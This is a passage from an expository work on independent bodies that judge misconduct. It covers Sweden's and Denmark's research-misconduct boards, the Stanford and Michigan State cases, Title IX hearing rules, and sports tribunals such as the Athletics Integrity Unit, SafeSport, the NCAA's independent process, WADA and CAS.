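Karolinska made the final decision under the same formal arrangement in 2015 and 2018. Outside experts found misconduct both times. The university rejected their conclusion in 2015 but accepted it in 2018, after a public scandal and under a different vice-chancellor.

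The case also harmed the doctors who complained. In April 2014, a colleague of Macchiarini reported one of them, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo, over a grant application. Hamsten found Grinnemo guilty of carelessness in 2015, but the university overturned that finding two years later (Karolinska Institutet, 2017). The 2018 decision held some of the complainants partly responsible for papers they had co-written, and they couldn't get a court to review it. Centrum för rättvisa (2024), a law firm that represents them at the European Court of Human Rights, argues that Sweden created its national board and a right of appeal as a direct result of the scandals they exposed.

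### Sweden's national board

The Swedish government ordered a review of the system on 1 October 2015 (Swedish Government, 2017), about a month after Hamsten cleared Macchiarini and well before the documentary. The resulting law created the National Board for Assessment of Research Misconduct (Npof), which began work in January 2020. According to Npof's *Årlig rapport 2024* (2025), the government wanted the change because universities had handled similar suspicions in different ways and because people doubted investigations by an employer with its own reputation to protect.

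The government appoints the board's members to four-year terms. The chair must be a current or former judge, and the other members are senior researchers. Universities must refer any case in which misconduct "may be suspected", a deliberately low threshold, to the board. Anyone else can complain to it directly, even anonymously. The board may also open cases itself, though it hadn't done so by the end of 2024.

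Npof covers public universities and most other publicly controlled research, but not private companies. It finds misconduct only if there was fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, this was a serious breach of good practice, and the researcher acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It normally can't consider events more than ten years old, but can make exceptions, for example when people's health is at stake. In 2023 it found misconduct in two more of Macchiarini's papers, one about a transplant he had performed in 2008.

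| Year | New cases | Misconduct found | All researchers cleared | Dismissed without examination | Misconduct found, as share of cases examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 29% |
| 2021 | 40 | 2 | 23 | 7 | 8% |
| 2022 | 47 | 7 | 23 | 10 | 23% |
| 2023 | 36 | 9 | 23 | 14 | 28% |
| 2024 | 32 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 41% |
| Total | 201 | 33 | 95 | 57 | 26% |

The share of guilty findings rose fivefold between 2021 and 2024, but this doesn't show that misconduct in Swedish science became five times as common. Npof guesses that clearer information on its website led to better complaints. The low overall share also leaves out many papers with real faults. In 24 of the 95 cases where the board cleared everyone, it found serious fabrication, falsification or plagiarism but couldn't establish intent or gross negligence.

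The people who designed the system expected about 15 cases a year, according to Universitetsläraren's *More found guilty of research misconduct* (2023). The first year brought 46, of which universities had already begun 11, but even the quietest year since has brought twice the expected number. The estimate may have been bad, or many people may be unwilling to complain to the accused researcher's employer but willing to complain to someone else. Individuals filed 124 of the 201 cases, and about half of the guilty findings in 2024 began with such a complaint. If universities had decided which complaints to pass on, some of these cases might never have reached the board.

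The board's own screening of cases is harder to check. It publishes its decisions on the cases it examines but not its dismissals, which make up almost a third of the total. Npof says most dismissals in 2024 had routine reasons, such as that the disputed text wasn't research or that the work had been done abroad, but outsiders can't check this from what the board publishes.

The board is independent of universities but less so of the scientific profession. Sweden has few active researchers in many fields, and potential expert witnesses are often reluctant to serve, partly because they might make enemies among their colleagues. The search for experts has lengthened cases, which took about eight months on average in 2024. Most researchers under investigation are eventually cleared.

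The employer still decides what happens after a guilty finding. Universities most often respond with training and information, and when they discipline someone, it is usually with a reprimand. A case at Halmstad University went further. In April 2024 the board found that a professor had intentionally plagiarized a student report. The professor took the case to three courts in turn and lost. In October 2025 the vice-chancellor asked a separate government board to decide whether the plagiarism was grounds for dismissal (Halmstad University, *Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board*, 2025).

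Universities also still judge lesser breaches, such as poor data handling. In 2024 they examined 50 and found against somebody in 10.

### What the courts did with the board's findings

Researchers whom Npof finds guilty can appeal to an administrative court, and more than half have done so. These appeals give outsiders a way to check the board's accuracy, which they didn't have when universities decided cases. By the end of 2024 the first court had ruled on the substance of 12 cases. It agreed with the board completely in eight, partly in two and not at all in two.

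Those numbers overstate the board's success in court, because a higher court later reversed some of the rulings in its favour. After rulings up to early 2025, the board's findings stood completely in six cases and partly in one. In the other five, the courts cleared everyone who had appealed.

All five plagiarism findings stood, but only one of the seven findings of fabrication or falsification stood completely. Plagiarism is easier to prove because a judge can compare two texts. To decide whether a researcher was grossly negligent in publishing the wrong image, a court has to know who handled the data and what each co-author should have noticed. In three of the seven cases, researchers produced evidence in court that the board hadn't had. It is also legally unsettled whether invented data count as fabrication if they make no difference to a paper's results. The board holds that they do,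 and the appeal court has disagreed.

The board evidently makes mistakes about guilt, even though it is made up of senior scientists, chaired by a judge, and has no stake in the universities it judges, so it needs somebody to correct them. The twelve cases don't show that half of its findings are wrong, because the sample is small and researchers presumably appeal when they think they can win.

Appeals can correct a wrongful finding of misconduct but not a wrongful clearance. Complainants tried to appeal 19 times by the end of 2024, and the court dismissed 17 of those appeals because a complainant isn't a party to the case. If Npof had wrongly cleared Macchiarini, the four doctors would again have had no way to get the decision overturned.

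The board's accuracy can hardly be compared with that of the old system, because universities had no common definition of misconduct before 2020 and their verdicts don't form a usable baseline. Universities could wrongly condemn researchers as well as wrongly clear them. Lund University dismissed a researcher in 2019 after accusations of misconduct, and Sweden's labour court later ruled that the university had failed to prove them. The court awarded her back pay and 125,000 kronor in damages, according to Research Professional News' *University failed to prove misconduct or unsound methods, judgement states*. Accused researchers therefore also have reason to want someone other than their employer to decide.

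### Denmark's smaller board

Denmark has had a national body for research misconduct cases since 1992, and Danish courts have rejected some of its findings. In 2015 a high court overturned a verdict of scientific dishonesty against Bente Klarlund Pedersen, a prominent medical researcher in Copenhagen. A law passed in 2017 replaced the old committees with the present board and limited it to cases of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism.

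Denmark's research minister appoints the board, whose chair must be a high court judge. In 2025 the other members were eight professors. Complaints normally go first to the university, which sets out the facts and refers possible misconduct to the board. Danish universities therefore have more influence than Swedish ones over which cases reach an outside body.

*Årsberetning 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Danish board Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed, lists seven new cases in 2025. The board ruled on the substance of ten cases and found misconduct in two. It sent five others back to universities, whose own committees handle questionable practices that fall short of misconduct.

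The board publishes every decision online in full, with names removed, so readers can follow its reasoning. For example, it found misconduct in a doctoral thesis with nine plagiarized passages but not in another with 38. The nine passages included some of the original author's analysis, while the 38 were mostly in a background chapter, where the board thought they mattered little. Readers may well disagree, but they can assess the decisions because the board explained them, whereas a university that announced only the two results would have looked corrupt or incompetent.

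### Where universities still decide

In the United States, a university investigates its own researchers and makes the first finding. If a federal public health agency funded the research, the university sends its file to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) in the federal health department. ORI reviews the file and can make its own finding of misconduct. The researcher may then lose federal funding, but can contest ORI's finding before an administrative law judge.

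The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) normally publishes about ten misconduct findings a year, which is few for such a large research system. Its *2025 ORI Annual Report* (2026) counted 446 allegations, 147 new oversight cases and 177 closed ones in 2025. In 2024 the office received 713 allegations and opened 117 cases, according to Holland & Knight's *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report*. ORI had published only two findings for 2025 when The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* appeared, after a year of federal staff cuts. Cases take years, so the cuts may not explain the drop in findings, but a reviewer that is independent of universities may still lose staff when the government changes.

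Even ten findings by the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) would be fewer than the 11 cases in which Sweden's board found misconduct in 2024, though Sweden has about a thirtieth of the American population. But the two figures measure different things. ORI covers only research with public health funding, and an American university can find and punish misconduct without a federal finding. Outsiders often never hear of those cases.

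A new federal rule, issued in 2024 and binding on universities from January 2026, keeps this division of labour. It gives universities more time, with 90 days for a preliminary inquiry and 180 for a full investigation, and requires them to keep a complete record of each case. It also bars the research integrity officer who runs the process from making the final decision, though the university still employs both officials. ORI had also proposed allowing itself to publish universities' own findings, but dropped the idea after universities objected.

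Finland and Norway combine internal decisions with stronger outside review. In Finland the university's rector decides, but either side can ask a national board for an opinion. One case in TENK (2026), the board's list of recent opinions, involved extensive breaches of good practice. The board found both the investigators' report and the rector's decision inadequate and sent the case back. Norway's national committee, Granskingsutvalget, hears appeals against institutions' decisions and published three appeal rulings in 2025.

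Britain relies mostly on publicity. Under a national agreement, employers of researchers are supposed to publish a statement every year saying how many misconduct investigations they conducted. The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *Analysis of research integrity annual statements 2025* (2025) reports that 75% of the statements for 2023/24 could be found. The other employers apparently either did not publish one or published it where it could not be found.

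### Stanford investigates its president

Sometimes the person suspected of misconduct runs the university. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist, was president of Stanford when its student newspaper, *The Stanford Daily*, reported in November 2022 that a journal was examining one of his papers for altered images. For years, scientists had been raising doubts online about several of his papers. In an ordinary internal inquiry, the president's subordinates would have judged him, so the board of trustees took over the case.

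The trustees formed a special committee of their own members. *The Stanford Daily* soon reported that one member, Felix Baker, ran an investment firm with an $18 million stake in Denali Therapeutics, which Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded. Baker left the committee. The remaining members hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge who worked at a large law firm, and he recruited five eminent scientists from outside Stanford to examine the papers.

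In July 2023, the scientists reported on 12 papers, five of which Tessier-Lavigne had led. At least four of those five contained apparent manipulation of data by other people in his laboratories. They found no evidence that he had falsified anything himself or known about the manipulation when the papers came out. But on several occasions over two decades, he had failed to correct errors decisively when he learned of them. He announced his resignation the same day and agreed to retract three papers, but remained a professor.

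The most serious allegation was that the biotechnology company Genentech had found fraud in a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease and covered it up while he worked there. The panel concluded that the allegation was mistaken, although the research had been sloppy. *The Stanford Daily* reported that some people who knew about the matter had refused to talk because the investigators wouldn't promise them anonymity.

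Many scientists thought the report was thorough, but others thought the head of a laboratory should answer for so much bad data regardless of what he knew. The report's criticism is easy to believe because Stanford lost its president over it. The finding that cleared him over Genentech deserves more caution, since the trustees had chosen the lawyer who ran the inquiry and some witnesses did not take part. Still, the trustees were freer than the president's employees to accept an unwelcome finding about him, and they published the report in full. The result might have been different if the allegations had been about the trustees.

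### Michigan State clears Larry Nassar

In 2014 Amanda Thomashow, a recent graduate of Michigan State University, told the university that Larry Nassar had sexually assaulted her during an appointment for hip pain. Nassar was a sports doctor at the university and also treated the national gymnastics team. He said that what she described was a legitimate medical technique, so the university's investigator needed medical advice.

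Michigan State's investigator consulted three doctors and an athletic trainer, all of whom worked at the university and knew Nassar. All four said that his conduct was medically appropriate. In July 2014 the university found that he hadn't broken its sexual harassment policy.

The university then produced two versions of the report. The one for Thomashow said there had been no violation. The version for Nassar and his dean, William Strampel, added that his methods could cause patients unnecessary trauma and expose the university to legal liability. Strampel told Nassar to follow new precautions, such as having another person in the room for sensitive procedures, but didn't check that he did. Nassar went back to work and abused more patients until September 2016, when the *Indianapolis Star* published other women's accusations and the university dismissed him. He is effectively serving a life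 sentence. Michigan State agreed in 2018 to pay $500 million to settle claims by more than 300 women and girls. In 2019, a jury convicted Strampel of neglecting his duty to enforce the precautions.

Later reviews mostly blamed the choice of experts. William Forsyth, a special prosecutor who investigated the university for Michigan's attorney general, said in 2018 that it had relied on people with close ties to Nassar and had kept its full conclusions from Thomashow. In 2019, the federal Department of Education also criticized the experts' lack of objectivity and fined the university $4.5 million for breaking a law on reporting campus crime.

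The four experts were judging a respected friend, though they may have been sincere, like the forensic psychologists who favoured the side they thought had hired them. The investigator could have called a specialist at another university. But outsiders can also fail. Campus police investigated the same complaint, and in 2015 the county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

Michigan State hired Patrick Fitzgerald, a famous former federal prosecutor, to review its own leaders, but he was also representing the university. In December 2017 he told the attorney general that no university official had believed Nassar was an abuser before the newspaper reports of 2016. Despite his reputation, this was a defence lawyer's argument. For years the university withheld about 6,000 documents as confidential legal advice, which made it look guilty. When the attorney general read them in 2024, she learned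 little new about who had known what.

### One person as investigator and judge

Michigan State handled Thomashow's complaint under Title IX, a 1972 law that bans sex discrimination in schools and colleges with federal funding. Because courts treat sexual harassment as a form of discrimination, American colleges must address complaints about it. From 2011 the federal government pressed them to handle these complaints faster and more seriously, and many adopted the single-investigator model, in which one official interviews the complainant, the accused and any witnesses, decides who is telling the truth and makes the finding.

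There is a decent case for letting the official who investigates a complaint also decide it. An official who has spent hours with both people may judge them better than a panel that meets them once. The older hearing panels often consisted of professors and students with little training. Complainants also avoid an adversarial hearing, the prospect of which might keep some of them from reporting at all.

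The objection to having one person both investigate and decide a misconduct case is that nobody tests her work. She chooses which witnesses to interview and what to ask them, then judges the evidence she gathered. The accused may face expulsion and a permanent mark on his record without ever being able to question his accuser. In 2016, a federal judge in a case against Brandeis University said the dangers of combining these powers in one person were obvious.

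A federal appeals court went further in 2018, in a case against the University of Michigan. It ruled that when a public university has to choose between two people's accounts, the accused must have a chance to have the accuser and witnesses questioned in front of whoever decides the case. The investigator in that case had found too little evidence against the student, but an appeal panel reversed her finding after reading the file, without hearing from anybody. Separating investigation from decision can therefore make a decision worse if only the investigator has met the witnesses.

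The Department of Education's 2020 rule addressed both problems. It barred the investigator from making the finding and required colleges to hold live hearings, where each side's adviser could question the other side and the witnesses. Both sides gained the right to see the evidence, to receive the written decision, and to appeal to someone who had neither investigated nor decided the case.

Civil liberties groups and lawyers for accused students welcomed the change. Victims' organizations opposed it for serious reasons. An aggressive lawyer may question a complainant whose own adviser is a volunteer found by the college. The rule also narrowed the definition of harassment and excluded most incidents off campus, so some complaints no longer counted under Title IX. People could support fair hearings without supporting those limits, but the rule combined them.

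In 2024 the department under President Biden replaced the 2020 rule. Colleges could again let one person both investigate and decide a case, and live hearings became optional in most cases. The new rule took effect that August, although courts had already blocked it in about half of the states. On 9 January 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky struck it down nationwide, and the department went back to enforcing the 2020 rule.

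The judge in that ruling objected mainly to the 2024 rule extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, and struck down the whole rule because its parts were connected. The question of who should decide cases played little part. American colleges therefore separate the investigator from the decider today largely because of a dispute over gender identity, and a future government could change the rule again.

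The 2020 procedures might have helped Thomashow, although people tend to see them as protection for the accused. She would have received the same report as Nassar and could have appealed. Her adviser could have asked the four experts how long they had known Nassar, in front of someone who hadn't chosen those experts.

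## Sports bodies: outside tribunals that worked, stalled or were abolished

American colleges now have to use different people to investigate and decide a case, but they still choose and pay both. Several sports organizations have gone further by handing cases to outside units, panels or courts, usually after a scandal. A federation promotes its sport and also punishes the people who make it popular, so it can lose medals, sponsors and ticket sales when it rules against a star. Sport has therefore tried more kinds of outside judge than police forces, churches or universities have. Several of those judges ran into trouble because of slowness, lack of money and other problems that had little to do with bias.

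### How athletics leaders sold protection from doping cases

In December 2014 a German television documentary accused Russian athletes of systematic doping and officials of hiding it. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the drug rules for most international sport, appointed a commission to investigate. *The Independent Commission Report #2* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2016) describes the commission's findings on the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF and now World Athletics.

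The hidden cases came from the biological passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over time that can reveal doping even when no test finds a drug. A passport case needs experts to interpret the values and staff to act on their opinion, so somebody can slow it down at many points. In November 2011 Lamine Diack, president of the IAAF since 1999, put his own legal adviser, Habib Cissé, in charge of the Russian passport cases. The commission knew of no other country whose cases had a special manager. Cissé asked the anti-doping staff for a list of pending Russian cases, which had 23 entries. According to press reports of Diack's police interviews, Cissé's job was to take such lists to Valentin Balakhnichev, president of the Russian athletics federation and treasurer of the IAAF.

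Athletes then paid to keep competing. In 2020 a Paris court found that the scheme had taken about €3.2 million from Russian athletes (Euronews, *Former athletics chief Lamine Diack jailed over corruption and breach of trust*, 2020). The court sentenced Diack to two years in prison, with two more suspended, and convicted five other people, including his son Papa Massata Diack, who did not attend the trial.

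Some of the federation's conscientious staff saved individual cases, though they couldn't remove the president. Papa Massata Diack had asked the Turkish runner Asli Alptekin, the 2012 Olympic champion at 1500 metres, for €650,000 to have her passport case dropped, and eventually took €35,000 in cash. Her case went ahead anyway. When a Turkish panel cleared her, the federation's lawyer, Huw Roberts, appealed on the last permitted day. Pound and colleagues praised Roberts and two others, but Roberts had also resigned over the delays to the Russian cases.

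The federation blamed a few rogue individuals. The commission rejected this explanation because those individuals included the president, the treasurer and the head of the anti-doping department. It also believed that far more staff had known about the problems than the federation admitted.

However, the same commission found that the federation was among the most active in the world at testing for blood doping and had generally followed up suspicious values properly. An outsider who audited its laboratories and counted its tests would have been impressed. The corruption affected a few valuable cases, after the federation had evidence but before it brought charges. The commission recommended that the federation completely separate anti-doping work from its politics and business.

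### The Athletics Integrity Unit

World Athletics created the Athletics Integrity Unit, which began work in April 2017. The unit investigates and prosecutes doping, bribery and other violations, including those by the federation's own officials. The table follows the federation's *Athletics Integrity Unit Rules* (2023). In September 2025, the federation's members amended the parts of its constitution that cover the unit.

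| Feature | What the unit controls | What the federation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Five voting members from outside the federation, with four-year terms | The member federations appoint them, on the advice of a panel that includes one member of the federation's council and one person whom the council appoints |
| Head of the unit | The board hires and can dismiss the head | A vetting panel must approve the appointment |
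| Staff | The head hires and dismisses them, and they work in separate premises | The federation is their legal employer |
| Money | The board draws up a budget | The federation's executive board decides the amount each year and whether the unit may keep what it doesn't spend |
| Rules | The board proposes changes | The federation's council decides |
| Findings in contested cases | The unit brings the charges | A separate tribunal decides, and the member federations approve its members |

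This arrangement would have stopped Diack's method. A president can no longer place his lawyer inside the anti-doping department, because he has no authority over its staff, and the unit must keep its files confidential from the federation. The federation could still weaken the unit by cutting its budget, but it would have to do so openly and for all cases at once. An official would find it much harder to get money from an athlete for such a cut than for delaying her own case.

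The Athletics Integrity Unit spent $11.9 million in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Part of this came from road races, athletes and their agents, and the shoe companies Adidas, Asics and Nike, and the Russian federation repaid some expenses. The remaining net cost was $8.1 million, close to the total budget of $8 million in the unit's founding plan, which Infobae reported in *Athletics Integrity Unit Begins Recruitment* (2021). Shoe companies have a conflict of interest because they sponsor many of the athletes the unit tests. Having them pay into a general programme, with no say in which athletes the unit pursues, reduces this problem.

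In 2024 the unit handled 100 doping cases against international athletes and recorded another 305 at national level. It made 56 of the 68 first decisions on international athletes itself, which it can do when an athlete admits the violation or gives up the right to a hearing. It lost to athletes three times that year, including to Tobi Amusan, the world record holder in the 100-metre hurdles. Three losses are too few to measure the tribunal's accuracy, but they show that it can rule against the prosecutor.

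The unit has also pursued the Russian federation, which had benefited from the old scheme. In 2019 the unit charged the federation's president and several other officials with obstructing an investigation, and the federation later admitted the charges.

The unit's caseload has grown quickly. Reuters' *Doping-Anti-doping system has 'stalled' as elite cheats slip through net* (2025) reports 62 international cases in 2021 and 100 in 2024. But David Howman, the unit's chair, told a conference in December 2025 that deliberate cheats at the top level were evading detection. Independence can stop a judge from hiding violations, but it doesn't help find them. Detecting doping takes chemical testing, informants and money.

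### The US Center for SafeSport

Larry Nassar, whom Michigan State University cleared in 2014, was also a doctor for USA Gymnastics, the national federation. The federation learned of a gymnast's complaint about him in June 2015. It hired its own investigator and waited more than five weeks before going to the FBI. It then let Nassar retire quietly and didn't warn the university, where he was still seeing patients.

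The president of USA Gymnastics told Scott Blackmun, the chief executive of the US Olympic Committee, about the abuse allegations against the team doctor Larry Nassar in July 2015. Ropes & Gray, a law firm hired by the committee's board, reported in December 2018 that Blackmun and one senior colleague had known for more than a year and done nothing to protect athletes. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FBI, an outside body, had also failed, treating the complaint without urgency and making basic errors.

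The US Center for SafeSport opened in 2017, and a 2018 federal law gave it authority over abuse in Olympic and Paralympic sports. The Center has exclusive jurisdiction over sexual misconduct, so a federation must pass such complaints on and may not decide them itself. The Center may take cases of emotional and physical abuse or leave them to the federation. The law also protects the Center from interference. According to GAO's *Amateur Athlete Safety* (2026), a yearly review by Congress's audit office, former employees of the Olympic committee must wait two years before working for the Center.

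The Center is stronger than the athletics unit in several ways, since no sports body employs the Center's staff or decides which sexual abuse cases it hears. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Congress requires the Olympic committee to pay the Center $20 million a year and to raise most of that from the national federations. The bodies that the Center polices therefore pay for it, but they can't cut the payment when they dislike a decision.

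The payment is fixed, so it can't shrink, but it also doesn't rise with the number of reports. The Center received 281 reports in its first year, according to NBC Sports, and nearly 9,700 in 2025. Its chief executive said that reports had risen by 160% since the $20 million payments began in 2021. The payment therefore came to about $5,400 per report in 2021 and $2,100 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The Center has asked Congress for another $10 million a year.

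The Center was already behind in late 2019, when it had about 1,200 open investigations and 40 employees, as Good Morning America reported. If reports arrive faster than investigators can resolve them, an agency that can't hire more people eventually has to spend less time on each case, turn cases away or close them without a finding. The Center has done the last two, and both partly undo what Congress wanted.

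The SafeSport Center now accepts far fewer of the cases it is allowed to refuse, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *In annual report, SafeSport Center says it is reducing time it takes*. Many of the cases it declines return to the federations, which are again judging their own coaches. Reports of emotional and physical abuse rose from 2,997 in 2024 to 3,751 in 2025, according to SwimSwam's *US SafeSport Annual Report Shows Decline in Sexual Misconduct Cases*.

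An administrative closure ends a case without deciding whether anyone broke a rule. In 2024, a commission that Congress set up to study Olympic sport criticized the Center for using closures to clear its backlog, which it said had "contributed to a lack of trust". The SafeSport Illusion's *The Calling*, a critic's newsletter, quotes the commission's example, a June 2023 letter in which the Center accepted jurisdiction over an athlete's claim in one sentence and closed the case in the next.

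The commission wanted Congress to forbid the Center from closing cases only because the victim would not take part. The Center has some reason to close them, since it cannot compel testimony and a finding based on an accusation nobody can question would be unfair to the accused. But some cases include messages, police records or complaints from other athletes, which remain useful when the victim withdraws.

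Exclusive jurisdiction makes it more harmful when the U.S. Center for SafeSport closes a case without resolving it. A federation has to stay out of a sexual misconduct case while the Center holds it. If the Center then closes the case and shares nothing, the federation doesn't know enough to protect its athletes. Critics called these closures a "black box", according to Newsday's *SafeSport annual report outlines progress in wide-ranging changes*, and the Center has since begun to release more information about them.

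Athletes and accused coaches both complain about the process. Defector's *What Will It Take To Fix SafeSport* quotes a critic who said that survivors had waited through years of investigation and had little confidence in the result. The accused may spend that time under temporary restrictions, before any finding of wrongdoing. Some of the accused were teenagers who could lose most of a high school career over an allegation that might never be proved. In April 2024 the Center introduced an alternative track for minors that replaces sanctions for lesser violations with a course. Only the accused, not the complainant, can take an unfavorable decision to arbitration.

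In April 2025 the Center's board dismissed its chief executive, Ju'Riese Colón. As Front Office Sports reported in *SafeSport Fires CEO Amid Scandal* (2025), the Center was under scrutiny for slow cases and for hiring an investigator whom prosecutors later charged with rape. Benita Fitzgerald Mosley, a former Olympic hurdler, took over in February 2026.

Some of the figures have improved since then. The number of cases open for more than two years fell from 103 to 26 during 2025 and to eight by June 2026. The U.S. Center for SafeSport's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also claims that fully decided cases now take 9% less time, based on a comparison of cases opened in the two years before and after its April 2024 reforms. This comparison probably overstates the improvement. A case opened in 2025 that will take three years to decide can't be counted yet, while most of the slow cases from 2022 have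 had time to finish. The comparison also leaves out administrative closures, so it can't show whether the Center got faster by closing more cases without a finding.

### The NCAA's independent process

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) runs most American college sport. Its enforcement staff investigate universities that break its rules, for example by paying recruits. A committee drawn largely from other member universities and their leagues then decides the case. Committee members know how college sport is run, but their own teams compete with the accused university and may later face the same charge.

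In 2017 federal prosecutors charged coaches and shoe company representatives in a bribery scheme in college basketball. A commission led by Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, recommended that outsiders decide the most complex cases. The NCAA set up the Independent Accountability Resolution Process for these cases, and it took effect in August 2019. A university, the head of enforcement or the chair of the committee that ordinarily decided cases could ask to have a case moved to the new process. A Complex Case Unit, staffed mostly by outside investigators and lawyers, reviewed the evidence and could add to it or discard parts of it. A panel of five people with no ties to NCAA sports then decided the case, and neither side could appeal.

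The process took on six cases. This Is Tucson listed when most of them entered.

| University | Entered the process | Decision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | March 2020 | September 2022 | 30 |
| North Carolina State | April 2020 | December 2021 | 20 |
| Kansas | July 2020 | October 2023 | 39 |
| Louisiana State | September 2020 | June 2023 | 33 |
| Arizona | December 2020 | December 2022 | 24 |
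| Louisville | February 2021 | November 2022 | 21 |

The independent process took about 28 months on average, not counting the time before a case entered it. Kansas received its charges in September 2019 and waited four years for a decision. The NCAA's *2021-22 Annual Infractions Report Executive Summary* (2023) gives the ordinary committee's average processing time for contested cases as 103 days. The comparison isn't fair, because that figure seems to cover only the committee's own part of the work, and the independent process received the hardest cases during a pandemic. But those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

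An oversight committee found in 2021 that much of the delay came from the Complex Case Unit reinvestigating what the enforcement staff had already investigated thoroughly, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The committee told the unit to accept the staff's results. This made the procedure faster, but it also made the outsiders depend on insiders' evidence, which they had tried to avoid by starting again. Until then, cases also had no firm timetable, so nobody had to explain why one was late.

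The outsiders also had no more power to obtain evidence than the insiders. The NCAA is a private association and can't issue subpoenas. It can punish a university or a current coach for refusing to cooperate, but a shoe company's consultant or a retired coach can ignore its requests. The reforms let investigators use evidence from court cases, which helped with people whom prosecutors had already questioned under oath. For everyone else, the new panel was independent but still had only a private association's investigative powers.

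Many observers thought the outcomes were lenient. The panel put all six universities on probation and imposed modest fines and some recruiting limits, but it didn't ban any team from a postseason tournament, the penalty that universities fear most. Kansas had faced five charges at the most serious level, but the panel found only lesser violations. Oklahoma State, where an assistant coach took bribes that were part of the same federal case, stayed in the ordinary process, and the NCAA's committee banned it from the postseason for one year.

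The panel may have been right to be lenient. Its members argued that a postseason ban mostly hurts players who had nothing to do with the violation, and years of delay had strengthened that argument because almost everybody involved had left. The ordinary committee may also have been too harsh, as rivals can be. There was no appeal, so nobody rechecked the findings.

In August 2022 the NCAA's Division I board voted to close the independent process once it had finished its remaining cases. The NCAA's *Division I Board of Directors modernizes infractions process* explains that more cases had arrived than expected and that they took significant time and resources. There were only six cases, so the planners must have expected almost none. *Arbitration, Mediation, and the NCAA Infractions Process* calls the system clunky but notes that it had been the only way to resolve a case completely independently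 of the NCAA.

The NCAA's board had written the panel's procedures and could abolish it by a vote, much as the Church of England's Archbishops' Council could close its safeguarding board. The critics' case was reasonable here, since a process that takes 28 months to produce a modest penalty deters few people. An AI lab that sent a disputed release to such a panel would probably have replaced the model several times before the panel ruled. A better design would have set deadlines and let the outsiders recheck a sample of the staff's evidence, as the agencies in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

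### WADA and the 23 Chinese swimmers

The outside bodies in these cases were judging others. When an overseer is itself accused, as WADA was in 2024, it is in the same position as any other accused organization.

Twenty-three Chinese swimmers produced 28 positive tests for trimetazidine, a heart drug banned in sport, at a competition in early January 2021. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen. It didn't suspend the swimmers, charge them or announce the results. The World Anti-Doping Agency could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport but decided that summer that it had no good basis to do so. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics weeks later. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and German television.

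WADA's director general then contacted Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud. His mandate, set out in WADA's *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine* (2024), was to determine whether WADA's assessment showed any sign of bias towards China, undue interference or other impropriety, and whether WADA's decision not to appeal was reasonable based on the case file.

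Cottier found no bias and thought the decision reasonable. His final report, which WADA released in September 2024, was more critical of procedure. He found that the Chinese agency had broken the rules by not provisionally suspending the swimmers, according to Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*. He also criticized WADA for not challenging the agency over this, and AFP's *Independent report clears WADA in Chinese swimmers case, adds rules need strengthening* (2024) reported that he found WADA's silence "curious".

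Critics, above all the head of the US anti-doping agency, objected that WADA had chosen both the reviewer and his questions. WADA defended his independence. Nobody has shown that Cottier was dishonest, and the questions matter more than his character. WADA asked him to decide whether its decision was reasonable, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it was right. WADA could have acted reasonably on the evidence in the file even if every swimmer had doped. The mandate also had him review the file rather than investigate the hotel kitchen, so he could not settle whether the contamination story was true, which most people wanted to know.

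Cottier's *Investigation Report* (2024) refers to appendices that WADA showed to members of its executive committee but withheld from the public for data privacy reasons. Outsiders could therefore read his conclusions but not all of the material behind them. As with Wilkinson's review for the Church of England, his criticisms of his client are easier to accept than the findings that clear it.

WADA had also appointed the commission that exposed Diack, and a former WADA president, Richard Pound, chaired it. Few people complained, because the commission investigated a different organization.

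The review didn't end the dispute. The US government withheld its $3.6 million contribution to WADA for 2024, which shows that an overseer's funders can use money to press for a stricter result as well as a softer one. WADA set up a working group on Cottier's recommendations, which reported in December 2024. It also considered a proposal from a separate review by World Aquatics, the swimming federation, for some testing independent of national agencies and local laboratories.

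### Who judges the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Appeals in most of these cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, a private tribunal that the International Olympic Committee founded in 1984. Athletes must usually accept its authority to compete. The losing side can appeal to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, but only on narrow grounds.

Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, lost at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in 2009 after her federation banned her for two years over abnormal blood values. She told the European Court of Human Rights that CAS wasn't independent. At the time, sports organizations picked 12 of the 20 members of the council that ran CAS. Those 12 chose four more to protect athletes' interests, and the 16 then chose the last four from outside the sports organizations. Both sides in a case had to pick their arbitrators from a list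 the council drew up.

The court decided Pechstein's case in October 2018 together with that of Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer. It held that she had no real choice but to accept arbitration, because the alternative was to give up her profession. CAS therefore had to give her the same fair-trial guarantees as an ordinary court. Five of the seven judges accepted that sports organizations could influence the list of arbitrators, but saw too little evidence that the arbitrators as a group lacked independence. The other two dissented because they thought the structure itself was enough to justify doubt about CAS's independence. Pechstein won on one point, that CAS should have granted her request for a public hearing, and received €8,000. CAS later changed its rules to allow public hearings in disciplinary cases.

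The majority wanted evidence that particular arbitrators were biased, while the dissenters looked at who had appointed them. An athlete can rarely prove such bias, so the majority's test is very hard to meet. The dissenters' test is easier for outsiders to apply, but a tribunal could fail it even if its members are fair.

The European Union's highest court took a different approach in August 2025. A Belgian football club, RFC Seraing, had sold part of the economic rights in some of its players to an investment company. FIFA, the world football federation, fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. CAS upheld the sanctions, the Swiss court upheld CAS's decision, and the Belgian courts ruled that they could not review the case again.

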